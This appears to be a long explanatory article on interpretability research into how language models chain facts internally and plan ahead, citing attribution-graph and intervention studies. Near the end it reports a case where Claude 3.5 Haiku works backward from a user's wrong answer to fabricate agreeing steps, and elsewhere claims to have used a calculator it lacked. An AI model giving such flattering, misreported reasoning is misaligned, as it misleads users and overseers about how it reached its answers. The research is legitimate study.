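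Both are signs of preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and can cause serious complications. The prompt does not contain the word, and the model wrote it only when it later explained its reply, but features that respond most strongly to "preeclampsia" were already active before the reply. The researchers grouped them with features for its symptoms and for general discussions of the condition. In the graph, the pregnancy features contribute most to this group, followed by the blood pressure features and then those for the other symptoms. The group then activates features for further signs of the disorder, including the two that the model was most likely to name. A smaller part of the graph represents alternative diagnoses, particularly gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

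The researchers then set the preeclampsia features to minus two times their normal value. Four of the five feature groups representing further signs of the disorder fell to zero and the fifth fell to 37 per cent, while the features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders barely changed. The model now suggested asking about decreased appetite and gave the other diagnosis in the graph, acute cholecystitis (an inflammation of the gallbladder), as a possibility.

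Unlike the Dallas prompt, where a single city determines the state, this prompt gives several clues that point to one diagnosis, and the model has to choose among several signs of it. The experiment therefore shows that an unstated middle concept can matter outside questions with a fixed chain of two facts. The evidence is less clear than in the Dallas experiment because some features in the preeclampsia group respond to discussions of the symptoms, so suppressing the group may have weakened the model's representations of the symptoms directly as well as through the diagnosis. The researchers did not swap in a different diagnosis, and they describe this as a simple case with textbook symptoms.

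They also traced three similar prompts. In one, features for bleeding around the brain promoted a question about neck stiffness, and in another, features for meningitis promoted a question about a rash. In the third, the model asked a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain, partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Those features received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, so the graph does not explain well why the model considered that diagnosis.

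### The same circuit in open models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". "Texas" features became active first, followed by "say Austin" features. There were again also direct paths from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the "Texas" features.

Lin intervened on the same circuit in Gemma. Suppressing the "capital" step changed the output to "Texas", suppressing the "Texas" step changed it to "Albany", and adding a California feature changed it to "Sacramento". These results are similar to those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though in that model "Albany" appeared after the suppression of "Dallas", not "Texas". Gemma also gives the original answer, "Austin", a much lower probability than Claude 3.5 Haiku does, only about 30 per cent.

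Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, extended the swap test to all 50 US states. They replaced manual grouping with a program that tests each feature on a few related prompts and sorts it by the tokens it responds to. For each of 2,450 ordered pairs of states, they suppressed the features for one state's answer path and amplified those for the other's. Gemma switched to the intended capital in 72.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent when they used randomly chosen features from the same layers and 4.2 per cent when they used features chosen only for their high influence in the graph.

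The 72.8 per cent figure is generous for the question here because, for each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. The capital features represent the answer, so a swap that includes them partly supplies it. The bridge entity is tested, as it was in the California experiment, only when the state features are swapped alone.

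| Features swapped, at one fixed strength | Pairs that switched to the intended capital |
|---|---|
| City only | 8.3% |
| State only | 24.1% |
| Capital only | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

Changing the unstated state redirected the answer almost three times as often as changing the city named in the prompt. This fits a circuit in which the path through the state matters more than the shortcut. But the low figure for cities is puzzling, because if the chain worked perfectly, a new city would lead to a new state and then to a new capital. Birardi and Paulo think the city features mainly represent what the model reads, not what it should produce. The fixed strength was also too high for many pairs, since most of the successful strengths their search found were far lower, so the table probably understates the effect each kind of feature can have.

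Some failures may come from gaps in Gemma's knowledge. The capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska were especially hard to produce, and Gemma often fails to rank them first even without intervention. The results don't seem to depend much on manual grouping. Swaps from the other 49 states to Texas produced "Austin" 40 times with automatic groups and 38 times with manual ones.

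All of these experiments rely on transcoder features, which might impose an intermediate step on a model that has none. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the city-state-capital case in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons. They measured each neuron before the MLP layer mixes it with the others, and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer, so the intermediate step is probably not just a product of the transcoder.

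### What the swap test rules out

Replacing the "Texas" features changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "Sacramento", although the words of the prompt stayed the same. This rules out a memorised sentence as the whole cause of the answer, because completing one would have given the same answer as before. The result also contradicts the strict retrieval view.

A memorised association may still contribute to the answer. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could come from the many texts that mention both cities, and the swap experiment did not remove the "Dallas" features where that shortcut begins. The strict retrieval view therefore explains one path in the graph but not the whole answer.

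The results also fit the looser version of the retrieval view, in which the model retrieves two stored facts in turn, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model must have learned both facts from text, because nobody could work out the capital of Texas by reasoning alone. The experiments show that the model can use the result of one recall as the input to another, and that the second recall still works when an experimenter supplies a different state. The second recall might depend on a general method for finding capitals or on a separate stored link for each place, and successful swaps are compatible with either. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that an attribution graph cannot directly show how a model stores facts in general. A handful of prompts is also too few to establish how often models form such chains.

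## How often models combine two facts without writing the middle step

To measure how often models chain facts as Claude 3.5 Haiku does on the Dallas prompt, researchers ask a model many two-fact questions and require it to answer without writing out any reasoning. They call each recalled fact a hop, so the Dallas question has two. Latent multi-hop reasoning means combining the hops inside the forward pass.

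The best models of 2026 are much better at combining facts without writing the intermediate steps than those of 2024. The earlier models often failed to combine two facts even when they knew both, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can sometimes combine four or five. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of question and on how the model learned the facts, so no single percentage describes the ability.

### Scores of recent models

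Testers first have to stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions. To test the models without chain of thought ("No-CoT"), the testers used prompts and restrictions on the output format that made each model begin with its answer.

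On one of these sets, called n-hop look-up, GPT-5.5 got 63 per cent right. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra answered all 1,000 questions in the same set correctly, including chains of ten hops, without using hidden reasoning tokens. It is unclear from the post whether the prompts contained the facts needed. If they did, the perfect score shows that Astra can follow a long chain, but not that it can recall each link from memory.

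The difference matters. When the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated the question several times, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two-hop and three-hop questions. From memory, it answered fewer than a third of two-hop questions. A typical question asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. These are the scores of three other models on questions of this kind:

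| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored less than 5 per cent. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 99.7 per cent of the single facts correctly and answered 96.8 per cent of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, so missing facts were not the obstacle.

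Claude 3.5 Haiku did very badly on the two-hop questions. This is consistent with the Dallas trace, because Dallas, Texas and Austin are closely related and appear in a lot of text, whereas Tesla's age at death is unrelated to chemistry. A clear circuit for familiar geography therefore doesn't show how well the same model links unrelated facts.

The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. These filler tokens add no information, but they give the model more token positions to compute with before it answers. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent, and Claude's to 17 and 5 per cent. The Gemini figures are also somewhat uncertain, because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. The test counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

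Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a set limited to better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini's fell from 60 to 53.

Astra can combine more than two facts from memory. Four newly written questions involve a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. They ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and differ only in how they identify the city. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's earlier model.

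| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of correct answers in 20 or 50 attempts at one question. The four questions were chosen as instructive examples from a set of only 24, so they illustrate Astra's limits but don't measure how often it succeeds in general.

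Models have also improved at tasks other than chaining facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before Astra's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The range is wide because the tests contain too few long tasks.

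### How a test rules out shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-hop question does not prove that the model took two steps. One such question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is the year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention her together with the United States, so a model could answer correctly without working out the year.

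To exclude this shortcut, a test must leave out every question whose first item and answer appear together in the training text. Checking only that the whole question is absent is not enough, because a model can learn to associate two names from any document that contains both. A careful test also leaves out questions that a model can answer from part of the prompt or by guessing a common answer such as the United States.

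On a 2024 test set that met these conditions, success depended greatly on the type of bridge entity, the unstated middle item. The best models combined the facts in about 80 per cent of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5 per cent when it was a year. The Dallas question, whose bridge entity is a US state, is probably closer to the easy end of this range.

This kind of filtering is hard to apply to closed models because companies do not publish their training text. Outside researchers can search large public collections of web pages instead, but two names that never appear together there may still appear together in a company's own data. Even with full access, researchers would have to search an enormous amount of text and recognise every way of referring to the same person or place.

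Researchers can address this problem in two ways. They can link facts that nobody would have a reason to mention together, as in the question about Tesla's age and the atomic number. This makes a shortcut unlikely but not impossible, and the questions are rather artificial. They can also invent facts and teach them to the model, so that they know exactly which items appeared together in its training data. But a model may store facts learned in brief extra training differently from those learned from ordinary text.

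### Second steps that begin too late

Early studies tested for the two hops inside the model as well as in its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For the first hop, they checked whether the model's internal recall of Wonder was stronger when the prompt indirectly described him than when it described someone else. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that recall helped the model use its stored information about his mother.

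For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts showed evidence of both hops. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first hop. Larger models were better at the first hop but no better at the second.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) offers an explanation for failures at the second hop. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass. Suppose layer 10 stores the fact about Wonder's mother, but the model does not identify Wonder until layer 20. Layer 10 has already run by then, so the model can answer only if a later layer also stores the fact.

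The paper tests this with back-patching. The researchers run the model on a question, copy a vector from a later layer, and run the model again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer. The layers in between can then use the result of the first hop. This often turned a wrong answer into a right one, as the explanation predicts.

Because there are many pairs of layers to try, some may appear to work by chance. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) tried 78 pairs and retested the best two. As a control, the researchers inserted a vector from a prompt with a different answer.

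| Run | Layer 16 to 13: patched / control | Layer 19 to 10: patched / control |
|---|---|---|
| First, 210 questions | 36.7% / 29.0% | 33.3% / 31.9% |
| Second, 420 questions | 38.8% / 36.0% | 40.0% / 31.2% |

The first pair did better in the first run, but the second pair did better in the next. In a third run, only the first pair beat its control by a clear margin. The paper concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where the second hop happens. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) goes further and questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers.

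A more direct experiment supports the idea that timing matters. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) supplied the correct bridge entity at different layers. Shi recorded a model's internal vector for an entity while the model read a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan", then inserted that vector at the end of a phrase that described the entity indirectly.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, inserting a vector for the bridge entity helped at layers 2 to 10 and failed at late layers. Across the models tested, it raised accuracy on the second hop from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent. Naming the entity in the question gave only 22–34 per cent, so a vector inserted early enough worked nearly as well as the name. A correct bridge entity may therefore be of little use if it appears late in the forward pass.

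### Facts that a model learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, taught models made-up facts to rule out shortcuts. A typical pair was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

They generated 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, the training data included the single facts as well as the two-hop question and its answer, so that the model could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the model saw only the single facts, always in separate documents, and was then tested on the two-hop questions. The researchers wrote each question in 30 ways to discourage the model from memorising particular sentences. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

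All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the probability the model assigned to the correct city, which was barely higher than the probability for a city picked at random from the other answers.

Balesni and colleagues also tested nine models from the Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT families on questions about real facts. When the models did not write out their reasoning, they scored zero in more than half of the question categories. The researchers concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine two facts without writing the middle step, and they called the failure on separately learned facts the two-hop curse.

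In 2025 Balesni, Korbak and Evans revised the paper, retitled it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and reached a different conclusion. In a new experiment, they invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned from ordinary text who created Scala.

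Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99 per cent of the time and the real one about 65 per cent. It answered only about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, but no training document could have linked a fictional person to the creator of Scala, so the model had to combine the facts itself. This is strong evidence against the strict retrieval view, and unlike the Dallas experiments, it does not depend on interpreting internal features.

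Models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but their own explanation gives some reason to doubt this. If "Russ" and "Showing" appear in one document, the model can learn to predict the second from the first, which is the kind of shortcut the experiment was meant to exclude.

A third success, with both facts in the prompt, avoids this problem because the model had never seen the names before. But some models have limited ability to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.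 After training on a trillion tokens of general text, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Larger models trained on more text may well do better.

### Why new facts are hard to combine

The order of the layers that store the two facts does not alone explain the two-hop curse. If a model stored facts in random layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50 per cent instead of zero. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to store the facts in the right order, with the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed.

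They suspect the bridge entity has to play two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay" as an output. To answer the two-hop question, it needs a representation of Hay that later layers can use as input to look up her birthplace. Training on separate facts may create the first kind of representation without the second. Written reasoning avoids the problem because once the model has written "Hay", the word becomes part of its input.

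Shi's experiments support this explanation. Shi changed facts that models already knew, for example by teaching them that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models stated the new fact at least 97 per cent of the time but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of the two-hop questions. They correctly answered 51 to 54 per cent of the same kind of question about their original facts, although those questions did not rule out shortcuts.

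In the fine-tuned models, the representation of the phrase describing the person's country was about as far from that of Japan as it had been before training. On one version of the questions, Shi replaced the vector at the end of that phrase with the original model's representation of the new country. Accuracy rose from 21–28 per cent to 35–55 per cent, depending on the model, so the second hop still worked when it received the right input. When Shi inserted the old country or an unrelated one instead, accuracy never exceeded 20 per cent.

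Shi then built this into training by adding the term

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person's name]", and e is the original model's vector for "Japan" in the neutral sentence, taken from the same layer. Minimising the term makes the vector that later layers receive for the description resemble the one for the country's name. Another term keeps the descriptions of other people unchanged. The training included no two-hop questions.

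On Balesni and colleagues' test with one invented and one real fact, the results were as follows.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 17% |
| With Shi's added terms | 41% | 49% |
| Upper limit: the question names the real entity | 66% | 67% |

A low score on newly taught facts is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a mechanism for combining facts. In these cases the model had the mechanism, but ordinary fine-tuning stored the new fact in a form the mechanism could not use.

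In all of these results, the second fact came from the model's original training. Shi also tested questions in which the newly taught fact came second, and models given ordinary fine-tuning answered 81 to 89 per cent correctly. Those questions are easier in one respect, because the answer is the exact word that fine-tuning taught the model to produce. In other settings, new second facts can fail for a different reason. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The networks learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop during training, but their accuracy stayed near chance, however long they trained, if they had seen that fact only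 on its own.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers don't have to learn the fact. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have only identified the bridge entity by the time the upper layers run, so the second fact has to be stored in the upper layers too.

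The researchers then gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the second half of the network repeated the first. This looped network could look up the second fact with the weights that stored it, and it succeeded on all types of two-hop question. Astra is reportedly also a looped transformer, which might help explain its long chains, though OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general intelligence.

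Zhang and colleagues' networks are small and trained on one artificial task, so the small-model objection applies to them. But GPT-4o, a production model, failed in a similar way when it had to combine two invented facts. In both experiments, the models had seen the second fact of each test question only on its own.

These failures limit what we can conclude from the swap experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, they inserted features that the model had produced while reading about Oakland. The second hop therefore received its input in a form it could use, and the swap bypassed the stage at which newly taught facts often fail. The mechanism may work on many familiar facts without working on every pair of facts the model can state.

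## Planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the rhyming couplet and the suggested answer

In the Dallas example, the hidden step through Texas helps the model produce the next word. Lindsey and colleagues also looked for hidden steps that bear on later words, and their best-known case is a rhyming couplet. The last word of the second line must rhyme with the first line and make sense after the words before it. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the end of the line may find that no rhyming word fits.

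### What counts as a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen propose counting a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept. That representation must cause the model to produce the word at some point after the next token, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning.

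Both conditions are about causes. Earlier studies often relied on weaker evidence, training a probe to predict a later word from the model's internal state and taking its success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could succeed just as well on a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The number four places ahead is easy to predict from the current one, but the model only has to add two at each step. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

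Hanna and Ameisen used short stories to demonstrate the problem. They asked several open models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The probes did fairly well on some models. The researchers then replaced the state at that position, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and usually kept the original one. The words before the animal also did little to prepare for it. One continuation featured "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many other animals.

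A representation can meet the first condition without meeting the second. While processing "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the representation probably did not affect the choice of the word in between, "is", which would follow whatever the capital was called.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

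Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". When the model always takes the most likely next token, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then pick the last word by two parallel paths, one favouring words that made sense and the other words that rhymed. The retrieval view leads to much the same prediction.

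In the attribution graph traced back from "rabbit", features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for rhyming words. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line-break token, before the second line begins. At the end of the second line, the features for both words feed into others that promote "rabbit" as the output. The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

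The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads those words. Only their position and their later effects suggest a plan. The position is weak evidence because Lindsey and colleagues often found that the model stores information on line breaks and punctuation. In chats, for example, features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks after the user's message.

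### Changing the word at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether these features affect the rhyme by altering them at the line break in the original model. They suppressed the features for the candidate words or for the rhyming sound, and in some runs injected others, including a "green" feature that had played the same role in a different poem.

They measured the effect in two ways. First, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and looked at how the model finished the line. Then they let the model write the whole second line from scratch, 500 times for each change.

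| Change at the line break | Completions of "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word of a new line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, several others 1% each |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
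| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

In the first column of results, suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit", seven words later, 95 per cent of the time, even though "His hunger was like a starving habit" maklittle sense. Suppressing the rhyming sound instead reduced both the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of their normal level, and the model chose animals that fit the sentence but don't rhyme. The rhyme and the meaning therefore seem to influence the last word separately, at least in part.

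Anthropic's summary that without "rabbit" the model writes a line ending in "habit" is true of a line that begins "His hunger was". When the model wrote the whole line afresh, however, suppressing "rabbit" reduced "habit" endings from 34 to 26 per cent and raised "it" endings from 34 to 44 per cent, with a wide scatter of other endings making up the rest. Suppressing both candidate words only slightly reduced endings in "it", such as "he just had to have it", so the model must have another way of reaching that rhyme. It may improvise at the end of the line, or it may have a third candidate at the line break for which the researchers found no feature.

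The researchers also injected the "green" features at each token position in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features there. Only the injection at the line break made "green" more likely as the last word. If the "green" features made the word more likely wherever they were active, injecting them nearer the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The line break is therefore the planning site, the position whose internal state carries the plan.

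These interventions are strong evidence of forward planning in this couplet. They also count against the retrieval view's prediction that nothing in the model's state at the start of the line determines the last word. But the experiments set suppressed features to −10 or −15 times their normal values and injected features to between 5 and 15 times a reference level. They therefore do not show how much the line break contributes without intervention.

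### Words that lead up to the rhyme

If the model plans backward from the rhyme, the planned word must affect the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore computed a second attribution graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like". This graph contained the same "rabbit" features at the line break. The "rabbit" features promote a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and that group raises the probability of "like".

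The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", dropping the comparison and using an adjective that suited the new noun. This is the best evidence for backward planning in the couplet, because the suppression also changed words that come before the rhyme and do not have to rhyme themselves.

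The injections of "green" support the same conclusion. When the start of the line was fixed, the three most common completions all ended in "green", and their combined probability was 41 per cent. In two of them, the model added "gremlin" or "rat's" before "green", as though to make room for it. When the model could write the whole line, the figure rose to 73 per cent, although the injection was only a third as strong. One of these lines was "freeing it from the garden's green". The model seems to reach the injected word more easily when it can choose the words before it.

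Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and with "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". It used the injected word both times, even though neither word rhymes with "light".

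The published examples vary in how well the rest of the line prepares for its ending. "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" clearly builds up to the animal, but "who tried to be helpful and green", from a poem about a bot named Claude, does not prepare for the colour. Another successful example ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature can push the model towards the idea of a rabbit-like animal as well as the exact word.

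A stricter test of backward planning would measure whether the words the model wrote under the injection make the injected word a more likely ending than the original words do. Hanna and Ameisen ran a test of this kind on open models and got mostly negative results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence for backward planning consists of the change from "like" to "a powerful", the second graph, and how the example lines read.

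### The poems without planned words

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say this may be because the transcoder has no features for some of the planned words, or because the model does not always plan.

The first explanation is plausible because a transcoder captures only part of a model's activity. Even with 30 million features, it may lack one for a less common rhyming word, and a plan for that word would then be hidden in the error nodes. The second is also plausible because some rhymes are so easy that a model could safely wait until the end of the line to choose them, as it may have done with the endings in "it".

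The 70 per cent success rate shows that the model can usually follow a word that an experimenter places at the line break, which fits either explanation. A more informative experiment would swap the whole internal state at the line break between two poems, without using transcoder features. If the second line then usually rhymed with the other poem, even in poems where the researchers had found no planned word, missing features would be the better explanation. Only Anthropic could run this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

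Joshua Batson, one of the paper's senior authors, said of planning that "this is probably happening all over the place" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. The couplets alone can't support so broad a claim, and the same paper includes a case in which the model did not plan a word ahead. Asked to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "BOMB". In the graph, separate groups of features promoted the individual letters, and the model never combined them into a representation of the whole word. It also had about a 10 per cent chance of producing a misspelling such as "BOMBO", an error one would expect from a model that assembles a word without planning the whole.

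### Working back from a suggested answer

The second case of apparent planning involves an arithmetic problem that Claude 3.5 Haiku could not solve directly. A user asks for floor(5 × cos(23423)), which is five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down to a whole number. The user says they worked it out by hand and got 4, and asks the model to check the result step by step.

The model writes that the cosine is about 0.8, that five times this is about 4, and that the user was right. The cosine is actually about 0.755, five times that is about 3.8, and the correct answer is 3. Since 0.755 rounds to 0.8, the written steps could look like a rough but genuine calculation.

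The attribution graph for the digit 8 in "0.8" shows a different route, which starts from the 4 the user suggested and the 5 that appears in the question and in the model's earlier remark that it would multiply by 5. These activate features for dividing by 5 and for the step from 4/5 to 0.8, which then promote "8". The model thus works out which cosine would give 4 when multiplied by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model's answer away from 0.8.

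Lindsey and colleagues compared this with floor(5 × √0.64), a problem the model can solve. The user again claims to have got 4, which is correct this time, and the model again writes 0.8. But in this graph the "8" comes from features for 64 and for taking a square root, and the suggested answer does not contribute.

The researchers then changed the suggested answer in both problems. In the cosine problem, the model consistently wrote steps that led to the number the user had proposed. In the square-root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct result, though with some second-guessing. This comparison rules out a rough calculation as the source of the 0.8. It depends only on the model's written answers, so it would hold even if the graphs were wrong.

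The model also handled the cosine differently when the prompt did not suggest an answer. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. It gave the cosine as −0.8939 and concluded that the answer was −5. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one.

On Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, the evidence from the cosine problem is almost the reverse of the evidence from the couplet. The evidence for backward planning is very good, because the model computes an earlier number from a later one and the earlier number changes with the target. The evidence for forward planning is weaker, because once the model has written "0.8", ordinary multiplication gives 4, and the model may no longer need its internal representation of the target. The user also supplied the target, whereas the model had to find "rabbit" by itself.

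Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model relies on the user's number at all. The explanation is probably in the attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. They suspect that features for flattery or using hints are involved. They point out that the example is artificial and that they had a good idea of what they would find.

### Predictions of later text or plans

A reader could accept all of these graphs and still deny that the model plans. Training rewards a model for predicting text, so a representation of "rabbit" at the line break might only be a prediction of how the line will end.

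In the simplest form of this reading, the forecast has no effect on what the model writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, describe how this could happen. If the line break attends strongly to the rhyming word before it, the line break's state will contain information about the rhyme whether or not any later step uses that information. They found this pattern in most of the open models they tested. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the features at the line break changed both the second line's rhyming word and the words leading up to it, so this explanation fails for the carrot couplet.

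A subtler form of the reading is that the model uses its forecast of a later word or answer to predict what comes before it. The people who wrote its training text often had a rhyme in mind before they finished a line, so a good guess about the last word makes the earlier words easier to predict. Similarly, a worked solution usually reaches the answer its writer expects, so 0.8 is a sensible prediction for the intermediate value when the text is about to confirm an answer of 4. This account fits every experimental result described here.

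Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model does more than predict its own output, because it considers several alternatives and because pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. The first reason is weak, since any forecast of an uncertain ending would give some weight to both "rabbit" and "habit". The second is much stronger, but it shows only that the model uses the representation, which is already part of the subtler reading.

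Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a forecast that the model uses in this way is a plan, because it causes both the later word and the words that lead up to it. The remaining disagreement is whether planning requires more, such as comparing possible endings by the lines they would allow. The experiments did not test whether the model makes such comparisons. One sign would be the model dropping a candidate rhyme that was present at the line break because no sensible line could lead to it.

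## Tests of planning in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the couplet experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so several groups have looked for planning in open models. Their conclusions appear to conflict, but the groups intervened at different places and had different standards for what counts as a plan. One group reports planning in all 23 models it tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. Another tested 14 models and found only one that uses the line break to control the rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

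### Early evidence about later words

A model's state at one token often carries information about words beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by copying the vector at a single token into a run on an unrelated prompt. A vector from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, should make the model write "New York City" there too. With a prompt trained to draw out this information, they recovered later tokens with more than 48 per cent accuracy at some layers. Guessing each token from the one before it gave about 20 per cent. For the token after next, accuracy was 95 per cent where the model was very confident and 26 per cent where it was least confident, so much of the information may concern phrases with predictable endings.

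In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways a model's hidden states could come to contain information about later tokens, which they called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position only because it will be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

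Ordinary training can reward pre-caching because the error at a later position depends on what the model computed at earlier ones. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is the sum

Σ_i Σ_(j ≥ i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j,

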